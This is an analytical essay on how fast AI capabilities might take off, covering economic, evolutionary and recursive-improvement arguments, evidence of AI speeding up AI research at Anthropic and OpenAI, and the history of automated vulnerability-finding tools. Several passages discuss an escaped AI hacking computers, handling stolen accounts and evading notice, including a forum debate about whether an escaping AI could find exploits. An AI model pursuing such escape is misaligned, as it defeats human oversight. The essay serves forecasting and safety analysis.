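Total output grows by 98% from year 0 to year 4, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. This takeoff therefore meets Christiano's main test for a slow takeoff, but not his additional eight-year test. Yet in year 0, AI produces about a hundredth as much as people do, growth looks normal, and an observer would see no sign that output would start doubling annually four years later. The model is only partly reassuring for gradualists, because it leaves about two years between the first startling growth figures and the first one-year doubling.

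Yudkowsky also predicts low economic growth today, because he expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until the world suddenly ends. Low growth therefore does little to show whether he or Christiano is right.

Revenue might better distinguish fast takeoff from slow. A believer in fast takeoff might think that, just before growth explodes, general AI systems could be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. If revenue passes $1 billion before growth explodes, two of the six ranges are ruled out. Believers in slow takeoff already expected revenue to pass that point, so the odds should move towards their view by a factor of 1 ÷ (4/6), or 1.5. At $100 billion, four ranges are ruled out and the factor is 3.

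Believers in fast takeoff could object that they never agreed to that spread of possibilities. They may think that the AI that eventually takes off will work quite differently from current language models, in which case their theory implies nothing about how much language models will earn. But if current systems transform the economy before the new kind appears, the takeoff will have been slow whatever happens afterwards. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore believe that current systems will level off before they transform the economy, and should have some reason for where they expect the levelling off to happen.

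Hacking barely shows up in growth figures, so the economic debate tests Christiano's argument only for AI as a whole. The argument could fail in the wider economy because useful AI spreads too slowly through ordinary businesses, but still hold for hackers.

### Weaker does not mean specialised

Christiano's premises establish at most that a weaker hacking system will come before a powerful general one. They don't establish the standard reply in the hacking dispute, which is that *specialised* tools will come first, because the weaker system may itself be general. If a laboratory trains a new general model every year and each is a little better at hacking than the last, every premise holds and the conclusion is true, even if nobody builds a specialised tool.

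Garfinkel argues against the "brain in a box" picture, in which one general system appears in a world that has nothing much like it. He treats generality as a matter of degree, so AI systems may take on a wider range of tasks year by year. The first system that can do everything a person can do may already be far better than people at most things, and Lempel and colleagues quote him as saying that it may share the world with other very competent systems "of different levels of generality". These could include narrow hacking tools and broader systems that can hack, write advertisements and plan a holiday.

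Eric Drexler comes closer to predicting specialised systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which many services take the place of a single agent with broad abilities. Each service performs a bounded task, and together they can eventually do almost anything, including developing new services. In software security, one service might pick out suspicious code, another might test it and a third might write the patch. When a new programming language became popular, a development service would build any services needed to handle it. Drexler expects that general agents able to rewrite themselves, if anybody builds them, will probably arrive in "a world already in possession of general superintelligent-level capabilities".

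Hanson sees Drexler's argument as related to his own. His concerns how big each improvement is, while Drexler's concerns how much of the work one system has to do. Either could be right without the other, since thousands of small improvements could all go into one enormous general system, or one major discovery could improve thousands of separate services at once.

Drexler's critics mostly dispute how long the services would stay ahead. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher quoted on Overcoming Bias, agrees that services will probably come first, because systems with a designed structure tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expects a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build one. This is the rejoinder about hacking tools applied to the whole economy. Hanson answers that people have long overestimated how easy it is to run huge firms or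 build large software without much internal structure. He may be right about structure, but a general system can also have plenty of internal structure.

Drexler's prediction also gives only limited support to the case for specialised tools, because the services he describes have bounded tasks but need not have narrow knowledge. A translation service might draw on wide knowledge of the world and still only translate. By the same standard, a general model used only to find software flaws is a service. Drexler's prediction could therefore come true in full even if the best flaw-finder at every stage were a general model with a narrow job.

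The argument that weaker systems come first is an argument for specialised ones only if a narrow system is easier to build than a general one of the same skill. This was clearly true of fuzzers, which programmers built cheaply long before language models existed. It is less clear for tools that have to understand what code is meant to do. Suppose, with invented figures again, that training a good flaw-finder from scratch would cost $200 million but earn only $150 million, so nobody builds one. Meanwhile, a company spends $1 billion on a general model and recovers the money by using it to answer customers' questions and write ordinary programs. Adapting that model to look for flaws costs another $5 million, so somebody does it straight away. People would then meet a weaker flaw-finder before a stronger one, as Christiano expects, but the weaker one would be an earlier general model with some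 extra training.

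## The case that crossing a threshold brings a rapid gain

People who predict a rapid gain after some threshold often start by comparing chimpanzees with humans. Someone who had watched chimpanzees crack nuts for a million years would hardly have expected a related ape to build a nuclear power station. Similarly, years of using weaker AI systems may give people a poor idea of what comes next. Others argue that general intelligence is close to all-or-nothing, or that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. These arguments have different premises, so refuting one would not necessarily refute the others.

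### Apes and power stations

The evolutionary argument goes like this:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design.
2. Human achievements are enormously greater.
3. So a small change in the design of a mind can enormously increase what it achieves.
4. AI developers may make a change of this kind, perhaps without recognising it beforehand.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human brain technology but less than 10% of the environmental impact. He asks where to find a primate that drives a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person. The argument is about how much a change in design can do and implies nothing about how long the change takes. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for evolution but a very long time for software development.

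Christiano replies that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction, which chimpanzees are quite good at, and not for usefulness. Usefulness could therefore increase sharply as a side effect, whereas AI developers do select for it.

He also thinks that this explanation limits how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the view that intelligence naturally arrives in leaps, and thinks the human leap was certain if that view is right. If she thinks the same leap had a 50% chance of happening for Christiano's reason, the evidence doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, and her confidence in the view should rise to about 18%. If she puts that chance at only 5%, the odds rise twentyfold to 20:9, and her confidence should rise to about 69%. The strength of the evolutionary argument therefore depends heavily on how plausible Christiano's alternative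 seemed beforehand.

Yudkowsky makes what he calls an argument from ignorance. He says natural selection works by adding genes and can't have added very many between the common ancestor and us, yet people became able to handle a huge range of new subjects at once. He concludes that there must be places where a designer can make a small change and "get a lump of capability out the other side". He concedes that deliberately aiming for generality should change the curve somewhat.

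His answer gives good reason to think that a short path from ape-like to human-like ability exists, but it doesn't follow that AI developers will travel the whole path without stopping anywhere useful. A company can sell a half-competent AI and use the money to build the next one, which has no parallel in human evolution.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's version of the argument in a review of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people spectacular power. Davis replied that the much larger increase from mouse to chimpanzee had no such effect. A chimpanzee's brain weighs roughly a thousand times as much as a mouse's, while a human brain weighs only three or four times as much as a chimpanzee's. Bostrom had also suggested that a superintelligence might compare to people as people compare to mice.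 Davis asked what would happen if the difference were more like that between an elephant and a mouse, since elephants are far cleverer than mice but do not run the world.

People who believe in a threshold can answer that they would expect a long period of little gain followed by a sudden jump. That is fair, but the history of brains includes only one such jump, and it occurred at or below human level. An AI that made the same jump would reach roughly human generality, so expecting a further jump from there requires other evidence.

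Culture might explain the cliff without any great difference in individual intelligence. Human brains have been about their present size for a few hundred thousand years, but people lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all that time and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. In the meantime, the stock of knowledge that people could learn from one another grew.

A small improvement in learning from others can greatly increase a population's stock of knowledge, even if its inventors are no cleverer. Suppose each generation invents one new trick and passes on a fixed share of the tricks it knows. If half survive, the stock levels off at two tricks. If 90% survive, it levels off at ten, and if 99% survive, at a hundred. If nothing is lost, it keeps growing forever.

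Yudkowsky leaves some room for the cultural explanation. He says the brain that evolved for chipping hand axes could scale up to nuclear engineering with some "added cognitive tech" that needed no new biology. Developers already train language models on a large part of what people have written, so the models have already received much of this cultural inheritance and will not get that gain again. But AI agents can copy their notes to one another without error, so if they begin to build up knowledge of their own, they could cross the same kind of threshold much faster than people did.

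### General ability as all or nothing

Yudkowsky himself argues that chimpanzees are useless because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and an understanding of heat. None of these helped any ape's ancestors to survive, so evolution would not have produced a separate instinct for each. It produced one kind of mind that could learn them all, which he says shows that there are ways to "eat whole swaths of domains at once".

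This applies to AI only if the most important work draws on many unrelated skills, a worker who lacks any one of them fails at the whole job, and a single underlying ability supplies them all. A machine would then be worth little, however many separate skills it had, until it acquired that ability and suddenly became worth a great deal.

The weakest assumption is that one missing skill ruins the job. This is false whenever people and machines work together, because people can do the parts that the machine can't. Current systems also cast doubt on the idea of a single underlying ability. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents did well at checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). These systems are plainly only partly general, which fits Garfinkel's view that generality is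 a matter of degree.

Yudkowsky can reply that current systems lack the deep ability he has in mind. In 2021 he said that GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality", which he attributed to memorising shallow patterns in huge amounts of data. The shallow kind has since turned out to be worth a great deal of money, but he thinks the deeper kind has yet to be found. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test because any weakness in a current system can be taken as a sign that it lacks the deep ability.

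The all-or-nothing view is more convincing for an AI working alone. An escaped AI that could break into computers but couldn't manage stolen accounts or avoid notice would have no one to help with those tasks, so one missing skill could make the whole attempt fail.

Automating the last few tasks that people still do can also speed up work far more than automating the earlier ones. Suppose AI does part of a job instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half, the whole job goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the speed by ten, as much as going from zero to 90%. Automation of a research laboratory could advance steadily and still speed up its work sharply near the end.

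### AI that improves AI research

The statistician I. J. Good gave the feedback argument its classic form in the 1960s. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Thorstad quotes Good's passage in *Against the singularity hypothesis* before criticising it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

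Partial feedback can begin much earlier, because it requires only that AI does some AI research and that better AI does it faster. An explosion also requires each improvement to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

A simple equation shows why. Let *A* be the ability of the best AI. Suppose research speed rises in proportion to *A*^*s* and the difficulty of further progress rises in proportion to *A*^*h*. Then:

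growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^*s* ÷ *A*^*h* = *k* × *A*^(*s* − *h*)

The growth rate here is proportional, like the interest rate on a loan, and *k* is a constant that sets the initial pace. If *s* is larger than *h*, the growth rate increases as ability rises. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant and ability grows exponentially. If *h* is larger, ability keeps rising but its growth rate falls.

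Every doubling of ability multiplies research speed by 2^*s* and the work needed for the next doubling by 2^*h*. In the following example, each doubling of ability makes research 50% faster, and the first doubling takes a year:

| Extra work needed for each new doubling | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 months | 7 weeks | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
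| 87.5% | 2.4 years | 7.5 years | 33 years |

Ten doublings multiply ability about a thousandfold. In all three rows AI helps to improve AI, but only the top row leads to an explosion. If the pattern in the top row continued, ability would become infinite at the end of year five, so the equation must stop applying before then, when laboratories run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. Bostrom's similar model has a steeper curve. As Thorstad describes it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Each doubling takes about 58% as long as the one before.

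The equation leaves out human researchers, who determine the rate of progress while AI contributes little. Feedback starts to matter when AI's contribution becomes comparable to theirs. This is the threshold in the feedback argument, and an AI can cross it without any jump in ability.

A single boost to research speed will fade unless another follows. Suppose a laboratory's human research effort grows by 50% a year, which is just enough to offset harder ideas and keep progress steady. An AI tool then doubles research speed once and never improves. Progress runs at twice the old pace at first, but slows to 1.5 times the old pace after one year, about 1.3 times after two and about 1.2 times after three, because the faster work uses up the easy ideas sooner. The laboratory stays ahead of where it would have been without the tool, but its pace returns to normal.

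### How quickly ideas get harder

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that rapid growth would then last long enough to leave people far behind. Most defenders of an intelligence explosion have in mind a machine hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, that gain would take about 20 years.

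Fast growth often flattens out. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell less steeply, by a factor of eighteen from 1971 to 2014, so companies had to put in vastly more labour and money to keep doubling hardware capacity about every two years.

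The chip example is weaker evidence against the feedback argument than it looks. An eighteenfold rise in the effort needed over 21 or 22 doublings means about 14% more work for each doubling. In the simple equation, an AI would more than offset that increase if each doubling of its ability sped up research by more than 14%. Chips are not AI algorithms, and ideas for better algorithms may run out sooner. Still, Thorstad's evidence shows only that *h* is greater than zero, while an explosion depends on whether *h* is smaller than *s*.

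Thorstad's better argument is that growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim, so its supporters must give strong reasons to expect the pace to hold over many doublings. Showing that *s* exceeds *h* today isn't enough. The table keeps the relation between the two constant, but *h* could rise as researchers exhaust one family of methods, and *s* could fall as experiments become the bottleneck.

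Yudkowsky answers that past research is a poor guide because people have never been able to improve themselves by reading their own source code and experimenting on copies of themselves. That is a good reason to be unsure about both numbers, so it doesn't strongly support either side.

### The pace inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence about the feedback. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the METR staff.

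The published measurement behind this uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

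METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, though this is very uncertain. Its staff are confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause it. They found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this information to estimate *s* and *h*.

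Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted material. He also explains why people outside Anthropic might have missed the change. Anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit that view.

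To double the rate of overall AI progress, research may have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, treats AI ability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms and compute each supplied half the growth at first, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

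Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Under a standard economic formula, progress is then proportional to the square root of labour when computing power stays fixed, so AI must make research labour four to nine times as productive for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. The boost also has to keep growing because new ideas get harder to find, so she puts the current figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve, which is close to her figure, although people don't always judge accurately how much a new tool has helped them.

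Kwa (2026) starts from a more concrete number: Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of research, and he estimates that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. On Cotra's assumptions, exactly doubling productivity would be far too small a boost, since algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be only 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast. But Kwa's figure is a minimum and covers only coding agents, so both estimates can be right.

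OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures something closer to everyday work, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

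Researchers also changed what they delegated during those months, so some of the gain may come from better choices of task. For example, an agent that succeeds at 79% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones would succeed at about 39% overall if a quarter of its tasks were easy. If half were easy, its overall rate would rise to 52% without the agent improving.

The ideas still came mostly from people, though this may be changing. OpenAI's interviewees credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment.

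Together, the two investigations are strong evidence that the feedback has started, but they do not show which row of the table describes it. A measured doubling could be the beginning of an explosion, a step up to a faster steady pace, or a boost that will fade once the easy ideas run out. A second measurement in a year would help greatly in telling these apart. If progress at Anthropic is by then four times the old rate, with no unusual growth in compute, the top row will look much more likely.

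Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for the rate of progress. Roughly, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones.

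Forecasters still disagree about what will follow, but less than they used to. Christiano, the leading gradualist of the earlier debate, now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, as Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026). This is consistent with his view that weaker systems come first, since they have been arriving for years. Ege Erdil sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50% (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

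### What faster progress does to a specialised tool's lead

The faster general systems improve, the less time a specialised hacking tool can stay ahead of them. But the speed of progress doesn't determine which of them leads. Suppose a specialised tool scores 14 points higher than the best general system on some test. If the tool gains 7 points a year and the general system gains 14, the tool's lead lasts two years. If the general system gains 28 points a year instead, the lead lasts eight months.

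But the toolmakers can also use AI in their own research. If they too double their pace, to 14 points a year, their lead lasts a year. If they build their tool on top of the general model, so that it gains a point whenever the model does, they may never lose their lead. And if the general system was already ahead before progress sped up, the specialised tool had no lead for the faster progress to shorten.

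METR's estimate may apply to flaw-finding better than to most other work, because it covers tasks with clear answers, and a computer can often check whether a reported flaw crashes a program. But the estimate comes from an index that combines many kinds of test, so the average could start to rise twice as fast while hacking ability rose much faster or hardly moved.

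## Which specialised tools existed, and where specialised ends and general begins

Specialised programs for finding software flaws existed well before capable general models. Researchers proposed one of the main methods in the 1970s, and by 2016 machines were attacking their rivals' software and repairing their own without human help. Programs that could turn flaws in ordinary software into working exploits were much rarer. By 2025 the best "specialised" systems contained general language models, so it is unclear which side of the dispute their success supports.

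### How the older tools work

A static analyser examines code without running it. It splits the program text into its grammatical parts, then works out which functions call which others and how data moves between them. Its makers write rules that describe suspicious patterns, such as text from a website visitor reaching a database command unchecked. The analyser reports every place where the code matches a rule.

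Static analysis has the major advantage of covering code that rarely runs. But an analyser often can't tell whether the program could follow a suspicious path, so many of its reports are false. In *Finding Bugs Isn't Enough*, Leano (2026) says false positives and duplicates often make up more than 80% of code scanners' findings, though his company sells a competing product. Static analysers also miss flaws that no rule describes. For example, a bank website's code may look tidy but let one customer approve another's transfers.

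A fuzzer runs a program and watches for crashes. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a well-known fuzzer, starts with a few sample inputs and changes them at random. If a changed input reaches a part of the program that no earlier input reached, AFL keeps it and changes it further. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that AFL can build up valid inputs this way even if nobody has told it what the program expects.

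Keeping partial successes saves a fuzzer a lot of work. Suppose a program reads a file only if it begins with a certain four-byte code. If the program checks one byte at a time, each correct byte gets the fuzzer to a new part of the program, so it needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all. If the program checks all four bytes at once, there are no partial successes to keep, and the fuzzer needs about 4.3 billion guesses, which would take 50 days at 1,000 guesses a second.

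Fuzzers are best at finding memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for its data. These errors often crash the program, and the fuzzer can report the input that caused the crash, so there is little doubt that something is wrong. Some memory errors, including Heartbleed, can leak data without a crash, so testers usually add checks called sanitisers, which stop the program when it makes a memory error. A fuzzer will still miss the bank's faulty approval page unless somebody writes a check for that too.

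Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run fuzzers continuously on open-source software. Google (2017) reported that the service often caught new flaws within hours after they entered the code, including memory errors and a few logic errors. It has since found tens of thousands of bugs, according to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026). But the service can test a piece of code only if someone has written a fuzzing target, a small program that feeds inputs to that code. Someone must also maintain the target as the software changes.

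Symbolic execution finds inputs by solving equations instead of guessing. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that doubles its input and does something interesting only if the result is 12. The tool represents the input as *x*, derives the condition 2*x* = 12 for the interesting branch, and passes this equation to a solver, which returns 6. It handles the four-byte code that might take a fuzzer 50 days to guess in the same way.

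Each yes-or-no decision that depends on the input can double the number of paths through the program. Ten independent decisions give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion. A loop whose length depends on the input can keep adding paths forever. Solvers also have trouble with some kinds of arithmetic, and the tool needs a model of everything the program interacts with, such as files, networks and the operating system.

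Researchers therefore combine the two methods. A tool called Driller mainly uses the fuzzer AFL, and adds symbolic execution to get past checks that AFL cannot. Bailey and Nicholas report a test on 126 programs in which symbolic execution alone succeeded on 16, AFL alone on 68, and Driller on 77, nine more than AFL.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested how far such tools could get without human help. More than 100 teams entered its Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. DARPA gave their systems unfamiliar compiled programs without the source code. Each system had to find flaws, exploit them in its rivals' copies and patch its own copy. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes more than 95 rounds in which the systems could also study one another's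 patches. Systems lost points for patches that broke a program or slowed it down.

Brumley's company built the winning system, Mayhem, which found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution. The 33% understates the contribution of symbolic execution, which often reached promising code and then passed it to the fuzzer, which found the bug.

DARPA had made the problem much easier than real hacking. The programs ran on a special operating system with just seven basic services, called system calls, while Linux has more than 300. Even so, Mechanical Phish, which came third, exploited only 15 of the 82 programs, and that was more than any other system. It had a list of crash types and a few techniques for each. A human attacker often prepares a program's memory carefully before triggering a flaw, but Mechanical Phish could not go back and do this, so it depended on the fuzzer happening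 to find a crash with everything already in place.

The final ranking is a poor guide to hacking skill. Mayhem broke down halfway through and stopped finding new exploits, but still won because of its defence. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later calculated that a system that neither attacked nor patched anything would have finished third.

The organisers of a contest for the world's best human hackers then invited Mayhem to play. DARPA (2016) quoted the programme's manager, Mike Walker: "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." Mayhem finished last of 15, with 72,047 points against the winners' 113,555, but the team above it had only 73,368. It was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days, and it exploited a line of code that a leading human team had suspected but couldn't exploit. Brumley's explanation is that the machine had precision and brute force, while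 people had intuition about where to look and could think up new classes of attack. Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its programmers had specified.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also had a human team competing at the same event, and they gave Mechanical Phish the team's inputs to each program as starting points for its own search. This helped it get much deeper into the programs, and it produced more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found. The specialised system needed someone who roughly understood what a program was for and how to use it sensibly, a role that language models were filling nine years later.

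Some of these tools also worked on real software. Brumley's university group had run Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs. Mayhem produced 250 exploits that opened a command line on the machine, at a cost of $21 each. Brumley compares this with a human expert who won $145,000 for three exploits, but the expert was breaking into fully updated web browsers, which are among the hardest targets. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, Goodman and Dinaburg (2018) describe how their firm used another system from the contest in commercial code audits.

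The standard reply in the hacking dispute was therefore partly true by 2018. Specialised tools could find flaws cheaply and in large numbers, and could exploit some of them, before any general AI system was much use for either task. But they had not come close to getting the world used to automated break-ins.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to August 2025 and used real open-source software written in C and Java. The organisers hid new flaws in programs such as the network analyser Wireshark, so that the answers could not be in any language model's training data. In a third of the scored tasks, a system had to search a whole program. In the rest, it received a recent change to the code and had to check whether that change had introduced a flaw, which is easier because it narrows the search.

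Systems in the contest earned points for an input that made the program misbehave, and three times as many for a patch. They could also judge warnings from a static analyser, or link related findings into a report. They did not have to turn a flaw into unauthorised access, so the contest measured finding and fixing flaws and provides almost no evidence about specialised tools for writing exploits.

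Seven of 42 teams reached the final. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written partly by contestants and organisers, reports that the finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The finalists together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). (The agency first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.) In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 22 planted flaws, or 37% of the total (DARPA, 2024). Both the language models and the teams' own software had improved between the two rounds, and the scores don't show how much each contributed. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* calls the 54 flaws "new vulnerabilities", but they were new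 only because DARPA had planted them for the competition.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Every team found at least one, and the systems patched 12 of the 25. These flaws are better evidence of practical value than the planted ones, since a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

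DARPA says that the contest's systems analysed 54 million lines of code. That figure evidently counts the same software several times, because the 24 projects that Zhang and colleagues list contain fewer than ten million lines between them. Wireshark, for example, has 4.9 million lines and appeared in seven tasks.

The other figure is an average cost of about $152 per successful task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending in the final as $359,000, enough for almost 2,400 successes at $152 each. But Zhang and colleagues count only about 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. The average must therefore include a lot of repeated work or leave out some of the spending. Dividing $359,000 by the 54 planted and 25 real flaws gives about $4,500 per distinct flaw. That seems a fairer estimate of what the contest's results cost, although it includes the cost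 of patching and of seven rival teams searching the same code.

### How much the finalists relied on general models

All seven finalists used commercial language models. About 94% of their spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models are general ones. The teams differed greatly in how much they spent:

| Team | Final score | Spending on language models | Share of the team's total spending |
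|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $29,400 | 28% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $21,100 | 53% |
| Theori | 210.7 | $11,500 | 36% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $12,200 | 16% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $2,900 | 5% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $1,100 | 3% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $600 | 8% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory early on and never recovered, and Trail of Bits and Theori both faded after a Wireshark task that needed about a terabyte of disk space. The teams that spent most on language models nearly always scored higher, but this doesn't show that the models caused the higher scores, because a system that crashes stops spending as well as scoring.

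Better evidence comes from an experiment after the contest, which ran ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on the programs with planted flaws for up to six hours per fuzzing target. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow elaborate rules. Plain fuzzing could therefore account for more than half of the planted flaws. The finalists' systems found 22 of the other 29 by some other means.

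Language models are probably why Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain all found flaws that fuzzing alone did not, since the three teams had added little else to basic fuzzing. The additional flaws were also the kind that a system able to read code should be good at finding. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system could read a recent change and work out what was wrong with it. Triggering others required a valid spreadsheet or PDF file, or an input that would still be dangerous after the program had decoded it. Nobody has rerun the finalists' systems without the models, so the size of their contribution is uncertain.

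The models failed on flaws that lay behind several steps of encryption, because small errors built up from one step to the next. But in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's Kathleen Fisher recalls that the teams that built the systems had expected traditional program analysis to win, and were surprised to find during the contest that AI had "a ton to add".

The teams gave the models very different amounts of freedom. 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzers to find flaws and used models mainly to suggest starting inputs. Trail of Bits (2025) made more than 100,000 requests to language models, but its engineers planned the work in advance and used a model only where older tools fell short. Theori let its agents decide much more. AI wrote more than 90% of the code for Fuzzing Brain's system, so general models helped to build the specialised tool as well as run it.

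Hardly anyone trained a specialised model. Two teams further trained openly available models, and only Team Atlanta used one in the final, a version of Meta's Llama that picked out relevant code for its patching agents. Zhang and colleagues explain that further training was expensive and uncertain and that suitable data was hard to get, while a team could just write instructions for a leading commercial model. The contest also made this choice easier by providing large credits for those models. Even so, it is a case of people adapting a general model because building a narrow one wasn't worthwhile.

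### The argument that people would have done it already

Long before the second contest, members of an online forum had argued about whether an escaping AI could quickly find the exploits it needed. One pointed out that tools based on constraint solvers, which symbolic execution relies on, were already finding exploits in operating systems and software libraries. A sceptic answered that such tools needed an enormous amount of computation and, even with big clusters of computers, worked only on small programs or isolated pieces of large ones. He argued that people would already have analysed a whole operating system if the tools could do it.

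The other side replied that an AI might well be running on a big cluster and would need only one exploit. They also said the sceptic's argument proved too much, because nobody was running even the existing analysers and fuzzers on all the software those tools could handle. One participant cited a 2014 paper by Fabian Yamaguchi and colleagues, who had turned program code into a searchable graph and found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel.

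The sceptic was right about symbolic execution. In 2025, Bailey and Nicholas still listed path explosion, slow solvers and program size as major obstacles. But he drew too broad a conclusion from the limits of one technique. OSS-Fuzz found tens of thousands of bugs mainly by running a cruder method, fuzzing, on many projects for years. Human auditors could also find flaws in large programs without exploring every path, and language models now let machines do something similar.

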